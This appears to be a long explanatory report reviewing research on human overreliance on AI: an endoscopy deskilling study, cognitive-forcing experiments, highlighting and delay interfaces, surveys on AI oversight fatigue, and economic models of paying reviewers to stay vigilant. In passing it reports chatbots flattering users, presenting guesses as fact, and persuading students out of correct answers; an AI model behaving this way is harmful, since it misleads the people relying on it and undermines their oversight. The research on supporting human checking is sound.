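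The doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of their performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, which they then used on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

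Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, although the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. One large change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed places for patients on their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have found fewer because they were busier. Doctors do most of their searching while withdrawing the camera, but the researchers had no data on how long this took, so they can't tell whether the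 doctors were hurrying.

The drop in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't recorded. They also had no comparison group of similar centres that never introduced AI, so they couldn't tell how much detection would have fallen over those months anyway. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), likewise warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

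Doctors also found fewer adenomas than expected when they did have AI. They found them in 25.3% of those examinations, more than without AI in the same months but less than before AI arrived. Earlier trials had put the average benefit of AI at about 8 percentage points, which would have meant a rate well over 30%. Two explanations fit the figures. The patients or the workload may have changed in a way that lowered every result, or the doctors' attention may have dropped so far that even AI could not make up for it. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the second, and suspect that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made less careful.

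The study gives little support to the conclusion one expert drew from it, in a comment for Britain's Science Media Centre, that AI still finds more cancers overall. If AI did, some people would ask why the doctors' effort matters. But the AI-assisted examinations did better only than unaided ones from the same months, and the study measured detection of adenomas, not cancers.

Even if AI caused the drop, it may not have eroded the doctors' skill. They still carried out 648 examinations without AI in the second period, about four-fifths as many as in the first. It seems unlikely that people with decades of experience would forget how to spot an adenoma while practising that much. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies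 with AI. Romańczyk, who according to Fortune (2025) had not expected the result, also attributed it partly to overreliance.

It matters to an employer whether a doctor has stopped looking carefully or has lost the ability to, because lost ability requires retraining. A doctor who has only stopped can start again right away if someone gives her a reason to.

The harm to patients is also uncertain. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at a rate of about 6 per 100 examinations in both periods. They found cancer in 6 patients in the earlier period and 8 in the later one. These numbers are too small to rule out a change, but they suggest that the doctors mostly missed less dangerous growths.

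### Little evidence of a general decline

The claim that AI damages thinking in general is well known largely because of a 2025 experiment at the MIT Media Lab. Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. According to *PAUSE*'s summary, participants who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what they had written. The researchers called the effect "cognitive debt".

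The last session, which bears on withdrawal, was much smaller than the rest of the experiment, with only 18 participants. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users remained less engaged in that session, when they wrote without the tool. Results from so few people can easily depend on one or two unusual participants. Weaker connections in the brain also don't mean that the brain itself is weaker, since someone who lets ChatGPT write her essay has less to think about. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue that the results could be interpreted more conservatively.

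Cash and colleagues doubt that AI will do much damage to basic abilities. Psychologists have tried for years to improve attention and memory with training exercises, but people mostly get better only at the exercises. If these abilities are hard to improve, they may also be hard to weaken. That doesn't necessarily follow, since a fit athlete gains little from extra training but loses a lot during a month in bed. Cash and colleagues also note that schooling seems to improve basic abilities modestly, so they leave open whether years of offloading, especially in childhood, could do some harm.

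The evidence is therefore strongest for a failure to learn, which Bastani and colleagues found in a large randomised trial that also showed the remedy worked. A loss of existing skill is plausible, but the only evidence reviewed here is one observational study with a serious rival explanation. Cash and colleagues cite that study as a sign of skill decay. They word the claim cautiously, but the study is too weak to support it. There is hardly any evidence yet of a general decline. The trials by Liu and colleagues don't fit neatly into any of these categories, because they found a short-term drop in performance among adults who had learned the skill long ago.

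### Why weaker checks may be hard to reverse

An employer can lift a cap on AI output at any time, and the reviewer will be as good at her job as before. Weaker checking may be harder to undo. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example spends two years skimming 96 items a day. Her employer then discovers a costly mistake and restores the old cap of 48, with ten minutes for each item. She used to catch three in four serious errors at that pace, but suppose she now catches only half. She will miss 2 of the 4 serious errors in her daily pile, where she used to miss 1. To get back to 1, the employer would have to cut the pile to 24, a quarter of what she was approving the week before.

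*Cognitive Debt* (2026) turns this idea into an economic model. Each person in the model has *cognitive capital*, the ability to reason and verify without AI, and *cognitive debt*, the AI-assisted work she could not reproduce, verify or correct herself. In every period she chooses how much of her demanding work to hand to AI and how much deliberate practice to do. Practice, which includes active verification, reduces the debt. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), based on a survey of students, describes how the debt could keep growing, because people who delegate become less able to do the work alone and so delegate more. Both papers describe what would happen if the ability to check fades without use, but neither shows that it does.

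None of the experiments tested checking as a separate skill. Students solved problems and participants wrote essays. The Polish doctors came closest to doing a reviewer's work, because they searched for something easy to miss. Checking work probably depends on the same knowledge as doing it, at least in mathematics. Bastani and colleagues think learning matters partly because AI makes mistakes and its users have to check it.

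If checking does need practice, reviewing a sample is the easiest of the three forms of weaker checking to reverse. A reviewer who examines 48 of the 96 items thoroughly and lets the rest through unread gets as much practice as she would under the cap, so her skill should survive. A reviewer who skims all 96 gets almost no practice at careful reading, and one whose employer has replaced her checks with a machine's gets no practice at all.

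The better-supported danger is that the present reviewer's successor may never learn to check thoroughly. The present reviewer learned her trade by drafting documents herself. If the next one has only ever approved AI drafts, she may resemble the students with GPT Base, who did well until they had to work alone. An employer who wanted to return to thorough checks in ten years would then have nobody to assign to them, even if no experienced reviewer had lost any skill. A cap on AI output won't prevent this if trainees still let AI do their drafting. They need to do some work themselves, or to use an assistant that gives hints.

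Losing skills would matter less if people could regain them quickly. People often relearn things faster than they first learned them, and a short course might restore a reviewer's accuracy. Cash and colleagues list refresher training among the open questions, along with how often people would need it and whether a skill fades more slowly in those who had learned it well. Organisations can also do without some skills. Most offices have lost long division, for example, but calculators are reliable and their rare failures are obvious.

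An employer who doesn't know which case applies can at least test how well her reviewers work without AI. If she already plants known errors to give them feedback, she can put some in items they examine without AI each month and see whether they catch fewer than they used to. The Polish centres could detect a drop only because they switched the AI off on some days and had figures from before they introduced it.

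## Withholding or delaying the AI's answer so that people think first

An employer can also keep reviewers in practice by requiring them to think before the software shows them the AI's answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, comes from medicine. Many wrong diagnoses happen because a doctor settles on an answer too early, even though she knows enough to find the right one. Hospitals have therefore tried checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and rules that require doctors to explicitly rule out an alternative.

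*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. The usual remedy for overreliance at the time was to have the AI explain its suggestions so that people could spot faulty reasoning, but it hadn't worked well. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people rarely work through each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

### Three rules tested on pictures of meals

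The experiment used 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They saw photographs of meals and, for each meal, had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in carbohydrates, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements, and 75% of the time it correctly identified the ingredient to remove. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the starchy ingredient and suggested replacing a different one, for example the broccoli instead of the rice.

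Participants either saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately or used one of three forcing rules. The rules required them to click a button to see the suggestion, to make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it, or to wait 30 seconds while the screen showed "AI is processing the image". Each participant tried two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The AI's advice was wrong on three of the 12.

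The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation immediately did far worse than people who had no AI. The forcing rules recovered a little under half of that loss. They helped less on the complete task, which also required choosing the right replacement. There, people followed wrong advice 30% of the time with immediate explanations and 26% with the rules, a difference small enough to be chance.

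The first row of the table is less encouraging, because the rules did not improve accuracy over all the questions. If they helped so much on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, they must have done some harm on the rest. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that when the AI was right, people picked the correct ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and 67% with the rules. That gap could be chance, but it is plausible, because people who have already formed an opinion will sometimes stick to it even when the AI is right.

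The three rules did not differ significantly from one another, so we can't tell from the experiment which is best. Other evidence suggests that making people press a button to see the AI's advice helps little, since most people want the advice. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open the chatbot themselves, but this did not protect them from its wrong answers. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, it made little difference whether people asked for the AI's advice or got it automatically.

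The experiment also tested one of the remedies that Shaw and Nave proposed for overconfident chatbots. In one of the two designs with immediate explanations, the AI also stated its confidence whenever it was unsure of its suggestion. People who used this design did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

### Lower ratings, and who benefits

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings only partly support this. People found the forcing rules more complex than immediate explanations, but they did not trust or like them significantly less, or find the task harder.

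The trade-off appears mainly in correlations. The more people trusted a system and wanted to use it often, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues see this as a sign that people dislike being made to think. But someone who catches an AI making mistakes has good reason to trust it less, so some of the low ratings may result from successful checking. Low ratings of that kind shouldn't worry an employer much.

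The researchers also concluded that the rules mostly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called *need for cognition*. When the AI was wrong, these people followed it 77% of the time without the rules and 57% with them. For people who enjoy effortful thinking less, the rates were 50% and 37%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The difference between the groups is smaller than that conclusion suggests. The rules raised the share of correct picks on these questions from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and from 9% to 26% among the others. Neither gain is likely to be due to chance. People who enjoy effortful thinking had a clearer advantage on the complete task, where they went from 2% to 11% correct and the others went from 3% to 6%.

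Oddly, without the rules, people who enjoy thinking were also no better than others at catching the AI's errors, although they were better in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Perhaps even they saw no reason to think hard about a stranger's lunch until the software required it. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than immediate explanations, while the others rated both about the same.

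### Questions about the AI's plan

In the meal experiment, people could look at the photograph and form a view before they saw any advice. A doctor with a scan or a loan officer with an application can do the same. But a reviewer of AI drafts often has nothing to judge until the draft exists.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a version of cognitive forcing with 214 participants. They did writing tasks, such as analysing a long set of product reviews, with an AI that produced both a draft and a plan listing the steps it proposed to take. The software asked some participants short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. Participants then judged whether the AI's work was ready to use and gave the AI further instructions.

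One group had to identify assumptions hidden in the plan. Another had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group got both kinds of question, and a control group got neither.

The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing participants' mental load. Asking both kinds of question added no benefit, and the researchers warn that it may do harm. The questions about assumptions may have worked better because they lead readers straight to the places where the AI misunderstood the request, whereas imagining a different plan can leave the faults of the actual plan unexamined.

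Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful than the ones that worked better. People's enjoyment of thinking and their familiarity with AI affected how readily they revised their judgement, but overreliance depended mainly on which questions they got. This finding is more hopeful than that of the meal experiment, since an employer can choose the questions more easily than she can choose reviewers who like to think.

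A plan is also much shorter than the work it leads to. If the AI has misread the assignment, a reviewer may be able to tell from a ten-line plan and send it back without reading a draft. But checking the plan won't catch an invented figure in the draft.

### Marking doubtful passages

Another kind of friction keeps the draft visible but interrupts the reader. Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested this with 140 of Accenture's research professionals. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that participants had 70 hours to complete two executive summaries using output from ChatGPT. An experimental tool coloured parts of the text.

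Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* describes an experiment that used three colours to mark AI output. Orange marked statements that might be untrue, blue showed material from the user's prompt that the AI had left out, and purple marked text that matched the prompt, internal databases or public information. The full-friction group saw all three colours, the medium-friction group saw only orange and blue, and the control group saw none.

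People with full highlighting found more errors and omissions than the control group but took longer. People with medium highlighting also found more, without taking significantly longer, and the researchers considered this the best balance. This makes sense because the purple highlighting gave people more to look at and mostly marked places where there was nothing to fix.

This experiment's advantage over the others is that its participants were professionals doing a task close to their normal work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, the researchers' own article, calls it a field experiment. But Accenture developed the tool and employs Chakraborty as its chief responsible AI officer, so an independent replication would be valuable.

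It is also unclear how much extra thinking the colours produced. Colouring a sentence orange shows the reader where to look, so the tool has already done part of the check. This helps if the tool is reliable, but if it misses an error, the reader may assume the uncoloured text is correct and read it less carefully than she would have without colours. A company that buys such a tool should find out how many errors it fails to mark.

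Afterwards, all three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they were more aware of the errors to look for. Chakraborty concludes that participants continued to overestimate their ability to find errors. The answers don't show that, because a participant who found more errors may be right that she learned nothing new. She may have found them only because they were coloured orange, and would then probably miss them again without the colours.

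### Slow answers that seem thoughtful

A delay is the simplest form of friction and is easy to add, but it may have the wrong effect. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to do three short tasks with GPT-4o. Some people did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and others did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become an artist. The chatbot began each answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group.

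On a seven-point scale, people who waited 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 on average, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. People also rated the answers as more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 compared with 6.19). These differences are small, but the longer wait did not improve the answers themselves, because the software requested each answer immediately and then held it back until the time was up.

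People often judge the quality of work by the effort that seems to have gone into it. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. An artificial delay resembles what Maynard calls an honest non-signal, except that it isn't honest. A colleague who takes a day to reply may well have thought about the question, but a timer holds back a chatbot's answer without any extra processing. The inference is still understandable, because some AI models do take longer to give more accurate answers, and a user can't tell which kind of delay she is seeing.

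Only five people, all of whom waited 9 seconds, described using the time well, for instance to plan the next question or reread the instructions. Waiting did not measurably change how often people sent new requests or copied the AI's text.

Tan and colleagues asked people directly how much they trusted the chatbot, and the ratings did not change significantly with the length of the wait. They did not measure whether people caught errors. NYU Tandon's summary of the study, *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, warns that people may trust slow systems too much. That is a reasonable worry about answers that seem more thoughtful than they are, but the study does not show that the delays increased trust.

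The wait in the meal experiment appeared to work, or at least did not do significantly worse than the other two rules, perhaps because people could work on the question while they waited. The photograph was on the screen, the question had a definite answer, and 30 seconds was long enough to find one. By contrast, someone who has asked a chatbot for a slogan has handed over the task and has nothing to do until the slogan arrives. Buçinca and colleagues expected their wait to work because people would form a guess and then compare the explanation with it.

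A useful delay should therefore give the person something to judge and enough time to judge it. Tan and colleagues suggest using the pause to ask the user a short question, such as what they expect the answer to include. The software could also withhold the AI's answer until the user has entered their own. None of these experiments compared an empty pause with one that contained a question, so this advice is an inference from how the tasks differed.

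The software should also be open about the reason for the delay. Tan and colleagues discuss research on deceptive design that describes pauses that only imitate deliberation. In the meal experiment, the message about processing the image was this kind of pretence, because the AI was simulated. A message such as "enter your own answer to see the AI's" is true and doesn't imply that the AI is using the time to reflect.

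### When the extra time pays for itself

Whether a forcing rule is worth having depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many more errors people catch with the rule, how much time it adds, and how much harm a missed error does. An example with invented numbers shows how these combine.

Suppose a reviewer makes 100 decisions with AI advice, and the advice is wrong in 10 of them. She normally catches 4 of the 10 errors. If she has to enter her own answer before seeing the advice, she catches 6, but each decision takes 30 seconds longer. Her time costs $60 an hour.

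The rule takes 3,000 extra seconds, which is 50 minutes and costs $50. For this money the employer gets 2 fewer missed errors, so the rule pays for itself if a missed error costs more than $25. As a formula:

break-even cost of a missed error = extra cost per decision ÷ (AI's error rate × increase in the share of errors caught)

In the example, this is $0.50 ÷ (0.10 × 0.20) = $25. A wrong dose or a wrongly granted patent costs far more, and a clumsy sentence in a newsletter costs less.

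The result changes a good deal with the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one thing about the example.

| Change | Cost of the rule | Extra errors caught | Break-even cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 2 | $25 |
| The AI is wrong in 1 of 100 decisions | $50 | 0.2 | $250 |
| The benefit halves as she gets used to the rule | $50 | 1 | $50 |
| Her own answer takes 5 minutes | $500 | 2 | $250 |
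| The rule covers only the 20 riskiest decisions, which contain 6 of the 10 errors | $10 | 1.2 | about $8 |

The last row is the most attractive for an employer who can tell which decisions are risky. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, judging partly by how uncertain the AI is. The rule would then rarely interrupt the reviewer, so she should be less inclined to resent it. But the employer has to know where errors are likely, and an AI that is confidently wrong will not trigger the rule.

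The calculation so far leaves out the possibility that the rule makes the reviewer reject more correct answers. If the reviewer rejects 4 more of the 90, and each takes 10 minutes to redo, that adds $40. The rule would then cost $90, and the break-even point would rise from $25 to $45.

In some jobs, such as medical diagnosis, rejecting a correct answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one. There the rule has to increase the total number of correct decisions, even before counting the time it takes. In the meal experiment, the rules raised accuracy by roughly 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by roughly 5 when the AI was right. If those effects held at other error rates, the rule would improve total accuracy only where the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. The AI in the experiment was wrong 25% of the time, which is why the rules barely changed the total.

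The 21% figure shouldn't be applied to a hospital, because it depends on an uncertain loss of 5 points among people choosing ingredients. But the direction is probably right. As an AI gets better, a rule that makes people doubt all its answers equally can prevent fewer mistakes and can lead people to reject more correct answers.

A forcing rule also reduces the number of items a person can review. With an extra 30 seconds per item, the reviewer from the earlier examples can finish 45 items a day instead of 48. If her employer adds the rule but still sends her 48 items, she will have to hurry, and reading less carefully may cancel out the benefit of thinking first.

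### Judging first and asking second

Anyone can follow the second rule from the meal experiment without special software. Before asking a chatbot, they write down their own answer, the main reason for it, and how sure they are. After asking, they compare the two answers and note what, if anything, changed their mind.

The direct evidence for having people decide before they see the AI's answer comes from the group of forcing rules that included a first decision without AI. Buçinca and colleagues also cite earlier research by Green and Chen, who found that people made better decisions when they saw an algorithm's recommendation only after deciding for themselves. People who see the recommendation first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Renée Richardson Gosline, the MIT researcher who led the highlighting experiment, makes the same argument in UNSW BusinessThink's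 *In praise of friction*. She says that when people receive AI-generated content, about 60 to 80% of their final work mirrors it. She doesn't explain how anyone measured this, and some of the similarity must be good text that people were right to keep.

The habit may also help people admit that they don't know the answer, which participants in the film experiments rarely did once they had access to an AI. Someone who has written "no idea" before asking at least has a reminder that she can't judge the reply from her own knowledge and needs another source if the question is important.

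But writing down an answer doesn't protect it from a persuasive chatbot. The students studied by Jones and colleagues also answered the questions before they got any advice, and the model still talked many of them out of correct answers. The study had no comparison group that skipped the first step, so these students might have done even worse without it. Their experience still suggests that people should write down a reason with their answer. People who remember only what they chose can easily be persuaded to change it, and a written reason lets them check whether the chatbot has addressed their argument.

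It also seems sensible for users to leave their own view out of the prompt. Chatbots tend to flatter, so a user who reveals her answer may get back only a more fluent version of it. Once the chatbot has answered, she can show it her reasoning and ask for objections.

The habit should also help preserve skill, because it guarantees some practice on every question. The Turkish trial with the chatbot that gave pupils hints instead of answers supports this only indirectly. People can also easily drop a private rule when a question is difficult, as the students' behaviour in the later game experiment suggests. Trying first is most useful on difficult questions, but people are also least inclined to do it then, which is an argument for letting software enforce the rule where mistakes are serious.

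### Whether the effect lasts

The experiments with forcing rules were short. People spent about 15 minutes on the meals, and Accenture's professionals completed only two summaries. Gosline told UNSW BusinessThink that people get used to friction quickly and may soon stop noticing it, so she advises organisations to keep changing it. She offered no data for this, but the way people click away cookie notices makes it believable.

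The meal experiment does not show how people behave after they have faced the same rule a thousand times. A tired reviewer who has to enter an answer before she sees the AI's can type anything and move on. If she has to wait for the AI's answer, she can check her phone instead of thinking, and if she has to answer a question about the plan's assumptions, she can give the same reply every day.

Accenture also uses friction in its own business. Stackpole reports that anyone who starts an AI project there must answer four questions about its risks, and that high-risk projects automatically get additional oversight. Chakraborty says this helps overall but gives no figures on errors before and after. A convincing field trial would randomly assign some teams to a forcing rule, plant errors in every team's work and compare the teams after six months.

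An employer who has reviewers record their own answers before seeing the AI's can watch for signs that the practice is becoming less effective, without running a trial. If the first answers get shorter, arrive within two seconds or become less accurate over the months, reviewers have probably stopped thinking about them. The same record shows how well each reviewer judges without the AI's answer, so the employer no longer needs a separate monthly test for declining skills. The employer needs to know the correct answers to at least some of the items, and can use the items with planted errors for this.

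## Limits for workers who supervise several AI tools

Forcing rules change how a person reviews each item, but many workers also supervise several AI tools at once. In March 2026 the *Harvard Business Review* published a survey about the strain of this work by researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and the University of California, Riverside. The researchers recommended limiting how many AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) one person runs at once.

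### A survey of "AI brain fry"

Researchers surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that they asked workers whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Of those who used AI, 14% said yes. The researchers call this fatigue "AI brain fry". The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* gives rates from 6% in legal departments to 26% in marketing.

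To answer the question, people have to identify the cause of their fatigue as well as report it. Someone who is exhausted after a week of deadlines, meetings and chatbots can't easily tell how much of it came from the chatbots. The word "ever" covers anything from a single bad afternoon to a daily problem. So the 14% are people who believe AI has exhausted them at least once.

*‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that people whose AI work needed a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting generated text, spent 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than people whose AI work needed less. One engineering manager told the researchers, "I was working harder to manage the tools than to actually solve the problem." But people who used AI to take over repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower. The strain therefore seems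 to go with checking AI's work more than with using AI.

People rated their own productivity higher with two tools than with one, and highest with three. These ratings fell with four or more, but press accounts differ on how far. Rogelberg writes that productivity "plummeted", whereas Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* mentions only that additional tools reduced the gains. If the gains only shrink, someone with five tools may still get more done than someone with one. Self-ratings can't show whether she does, because a person with many half-finished drafts may feel unproductive on a day when she has finished a lot.

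Workers with brain fry also reported 39% more major errors, and 34% of them intended to quit, compared with 25% of the others. Workers could report only the errors they knew about, and tired reviewers may miss more of them, so the true difference in errors could be larger, or smaller if unhappy people remember more of their mistakes.

### Two surveys in which people thought less

Workers in BCG's survey who did a lot of AI oversight reported more mental effort, but two other surveys found people who thought less when they used AI. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University of 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Each described three real tasks, for a total of 936 usable examples. For each task, they reported whether they had thought critically and how confident they were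 in the AI's ability and their own ability to do it.

The 319 participants reported critical thinking on 59% of the tasks. They were less likely to report it when they were confident the AI could do the task, and more likely when they were confident in themselves. Of the participants, 114 described checking the AI's output against outside sources or their own knowledge, and 23 described checking the sources the AI cited.

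Lee and colleagues emphasise a correlation between thinking less and being confident in the AI on the particular task, and they measured general trust in AI separately. Thinking less is often sensible when the AI is good at the task, such as correcting the commas in an email. The survey did not establish whether the AI's output was correct, so it can't show which people thought too little or that trust in AI makes people careless.

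People in this survey mostly said that critical thinking took less effort with AI. This may not contradict the BCG survey, which made a different comparison. Lee and colleagues asked people to compare a task done with AI to the same task without it, while BCG compared people who oversee AI a lot with people who oversee it less. Both results could be true of one worker if AI makes each report easier to write but her employer now expects five instead of one.

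*Thinking Less, Trusting More* surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities in spring 2025. Students who trusted AI more used it more, and heavier users reported less reflection, less critical thinking and somewhat less desire to understand why an answer is right. Students whose use was one standard deviation above average scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower on reflection, a large difference.

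Students who liked new technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers were more prone to this pattern, and earlier experience with AI did not protect against it. This only weakly supports Maynard's speculation that sophisticated users may be more exposed, because a student can be good with computers and still know too little physics to spot a mistake.

None of the three surveys can show cause and effect, because each asked people about themselves only once and none assigned them to use more or less AI. The influence may run the other way: an overwhelmed worker might adopt a fourth tool to catch up, and a student who never enjoyed reflecting might be more likely to use a chatbot for homework. The survey of students acknowledges that it found only associations.

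An employer who demands more output may also cause both the AI use and the fatigue, by giving people more tools and exhausting them with deadlines. In BCG's survey, people who thought their company expected more from them because of AI were more tired, and people whose employers valued work-life balance had fatigue scores 28% lower. Some of the apparent effect of overseeing AI may therefore be due to bad management. To separate the two, an employer would have to randomly assign workers to use two tools or five, give everyone the same number of items to review, and count the errors they missed.

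BCG also advises companies on introducing AI, so it stands to gain if they decide they must redesign jobs around it. The results are still worth considering, but it would be better if someone else repeated them. The Decoder adds that the fatigue may last only while people get used to new tools.

### Too much to check, or too little to stay alert

Hallsworth thinks people who supervise AI will face two opposite problems. One is the verification burden, which BCG's exhausted overseers describe. The other is what he calls *vigilance atrophy*, the loss of alertness in someone who watches a system that rarely needs intervention. He expects it in radiologists who sign off scans that an AI has already read, and in compliance officers who approve most of the transactions that a model has sorted for them.

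An overloaded reviewer needs fewer items, or an interface that makes each one easier to judge. A reviewer who is bored and has lost her alertness needs more to do, such as practising the work herself. An employer who confuses the two problems might halve a bored reviewer's queue, leaving her even less to keep her alert, or give extra exercises to an overloaded reviewer who already can't manage her queue. Hallsworth adds that one person can have both problems on the same day, and may become too exhausted to care whether she catches anything.

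The problem can change as the AI improves. Consider the reviewer who examines 48 items a day and finds 4 serious errors among them. If the AI improves until only one item in 1,000 contains a serious error, she will encounter one about every 21 working days. Naito cites research which found that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so the reviewer is more likely to overlook this error than any of the 4 she used to encounter each day. A cap on her queue won't help with that, because it doesn't raise the proportion of items that contain errors.

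Hallsworth suspects that language models make matters worse. They explain and qualify their answers as if they were checking their own work, though they often fail to detect their own errors. A supervisor may relax because of this apparent self-checking. Once she catches a model presenting a guess as fact, she may distrust everything, which is exhausting. He also wonders whether professionals who resent the AI will reject good work out of boredom or spite, but he admits this is speculation.

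### Why a better AI can cost more to supervise

Hallsworth mentions a new paper on the "human-AI contracting paradox", an idea from the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they argue that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. Employers can't see how carefully someone reads, so they have to pay for results rather than for careful reading. But when the AI is nearly always right, the results look much the same whether or not anyone has checked.

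Suppose checking an item costs a worker $1 of effort and always reveals any error. She earns a bonus only when she finds an error. If one item in ten contains an error, she has to check ten items on average to find one, so the bonus must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If one item in 1,000 contains an error, the bonus must be at least $1,000.

The employer still pays an average of $1 per item checked, because he pays the larger bonus so rarely. But each error caught costs him more, and the worker takes on more risk. If she checks 48 items a day and one in 1,000 has an error, she has a 38% chance of finding none in 20 working days and earning no bonus. She would probably want a bonus of more than $1,000 to accept that gamble.

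Pay per item does rise as errors become rarer if the bonus is for correct finished work. When one item in ten contains an error, a worker who never checks still collects the bonus nine times in ten. Checking raises her chance of collecting it by only ten percentage points, so the bonus must be $10 for checking to be worth $1 to her, and she then collects $10 on every item. With one error in 1,000 items, the bonus must be $1,000 per item.

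| | One error in 10 items | One error in 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile | $10 | $1,000 |
| Average pay per item, if the bonus is for errors found | $1 | $1 |
| Average pay per item, if the bonus is for correct work | $10 | $1,000 |

If workers are paid a bonus for each error they find, someone has to confirm that the errors were real. Otherwise, workers can earn bonuses by "correcting" items that were fine.

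Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of the result. If pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. For a simple bonus, it grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the error rate, so the minimum rises a hundredfold between one error in 10 and one in 1,000. For more elaborate schemes, such as a bonus that depends on a whole batch, they prove only that pay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*. For a worker who values every dollar equally, that minimum triples over the same range. A well-designed scheme might therefore cost much less than one would expect from the $1,000 figure.

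The model also assumes that workers care only about money and effort, and that employers can't fine them for mistakes. A pharmacist who could lose her licence, or who would be ashamed to pass a dangerous dose, has reasons to check that the model leaves out. Knowledge at Wharton warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. This is plausible, but the model can't show how much norms help because it doesn't include them.

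### Cheaper ways to keep people checking

According to Knowledge at Wharton, rational leaders facing the paradox may delay the better AI, rely on it entirely, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. Hallsworth also notes that a worse AI may be the rational option.

A less accurate AI usually leaves more errors in the final work, even when a person checks it. Suppose a reviewer catches three in four errors. If the AI gets one item in ten wrong, she misses 25 errors in every 1,000 items. An AI that gets one item in 1,000 wrong leaves only one error, even if nobody checks its work. The reviewer would have to catch more than 99% of the less accurate AI's errors to leave fewer than that.

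An AI with predictable weaknesses is more promising. If the one error in 1,000 items always falls among 50 of a known type, the reviewer can check those for $50 of effort instead of checking everything for $1,000. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to leave a task to the AI as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing its output.

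Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy in their study let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent people the uncertain ones. This saves reviewers a lot of tedious work, but nobody sees the mistakes the AI makes when it is confident. An employer who adopts this policy should therefore still have someone check a sample of the automated cases.

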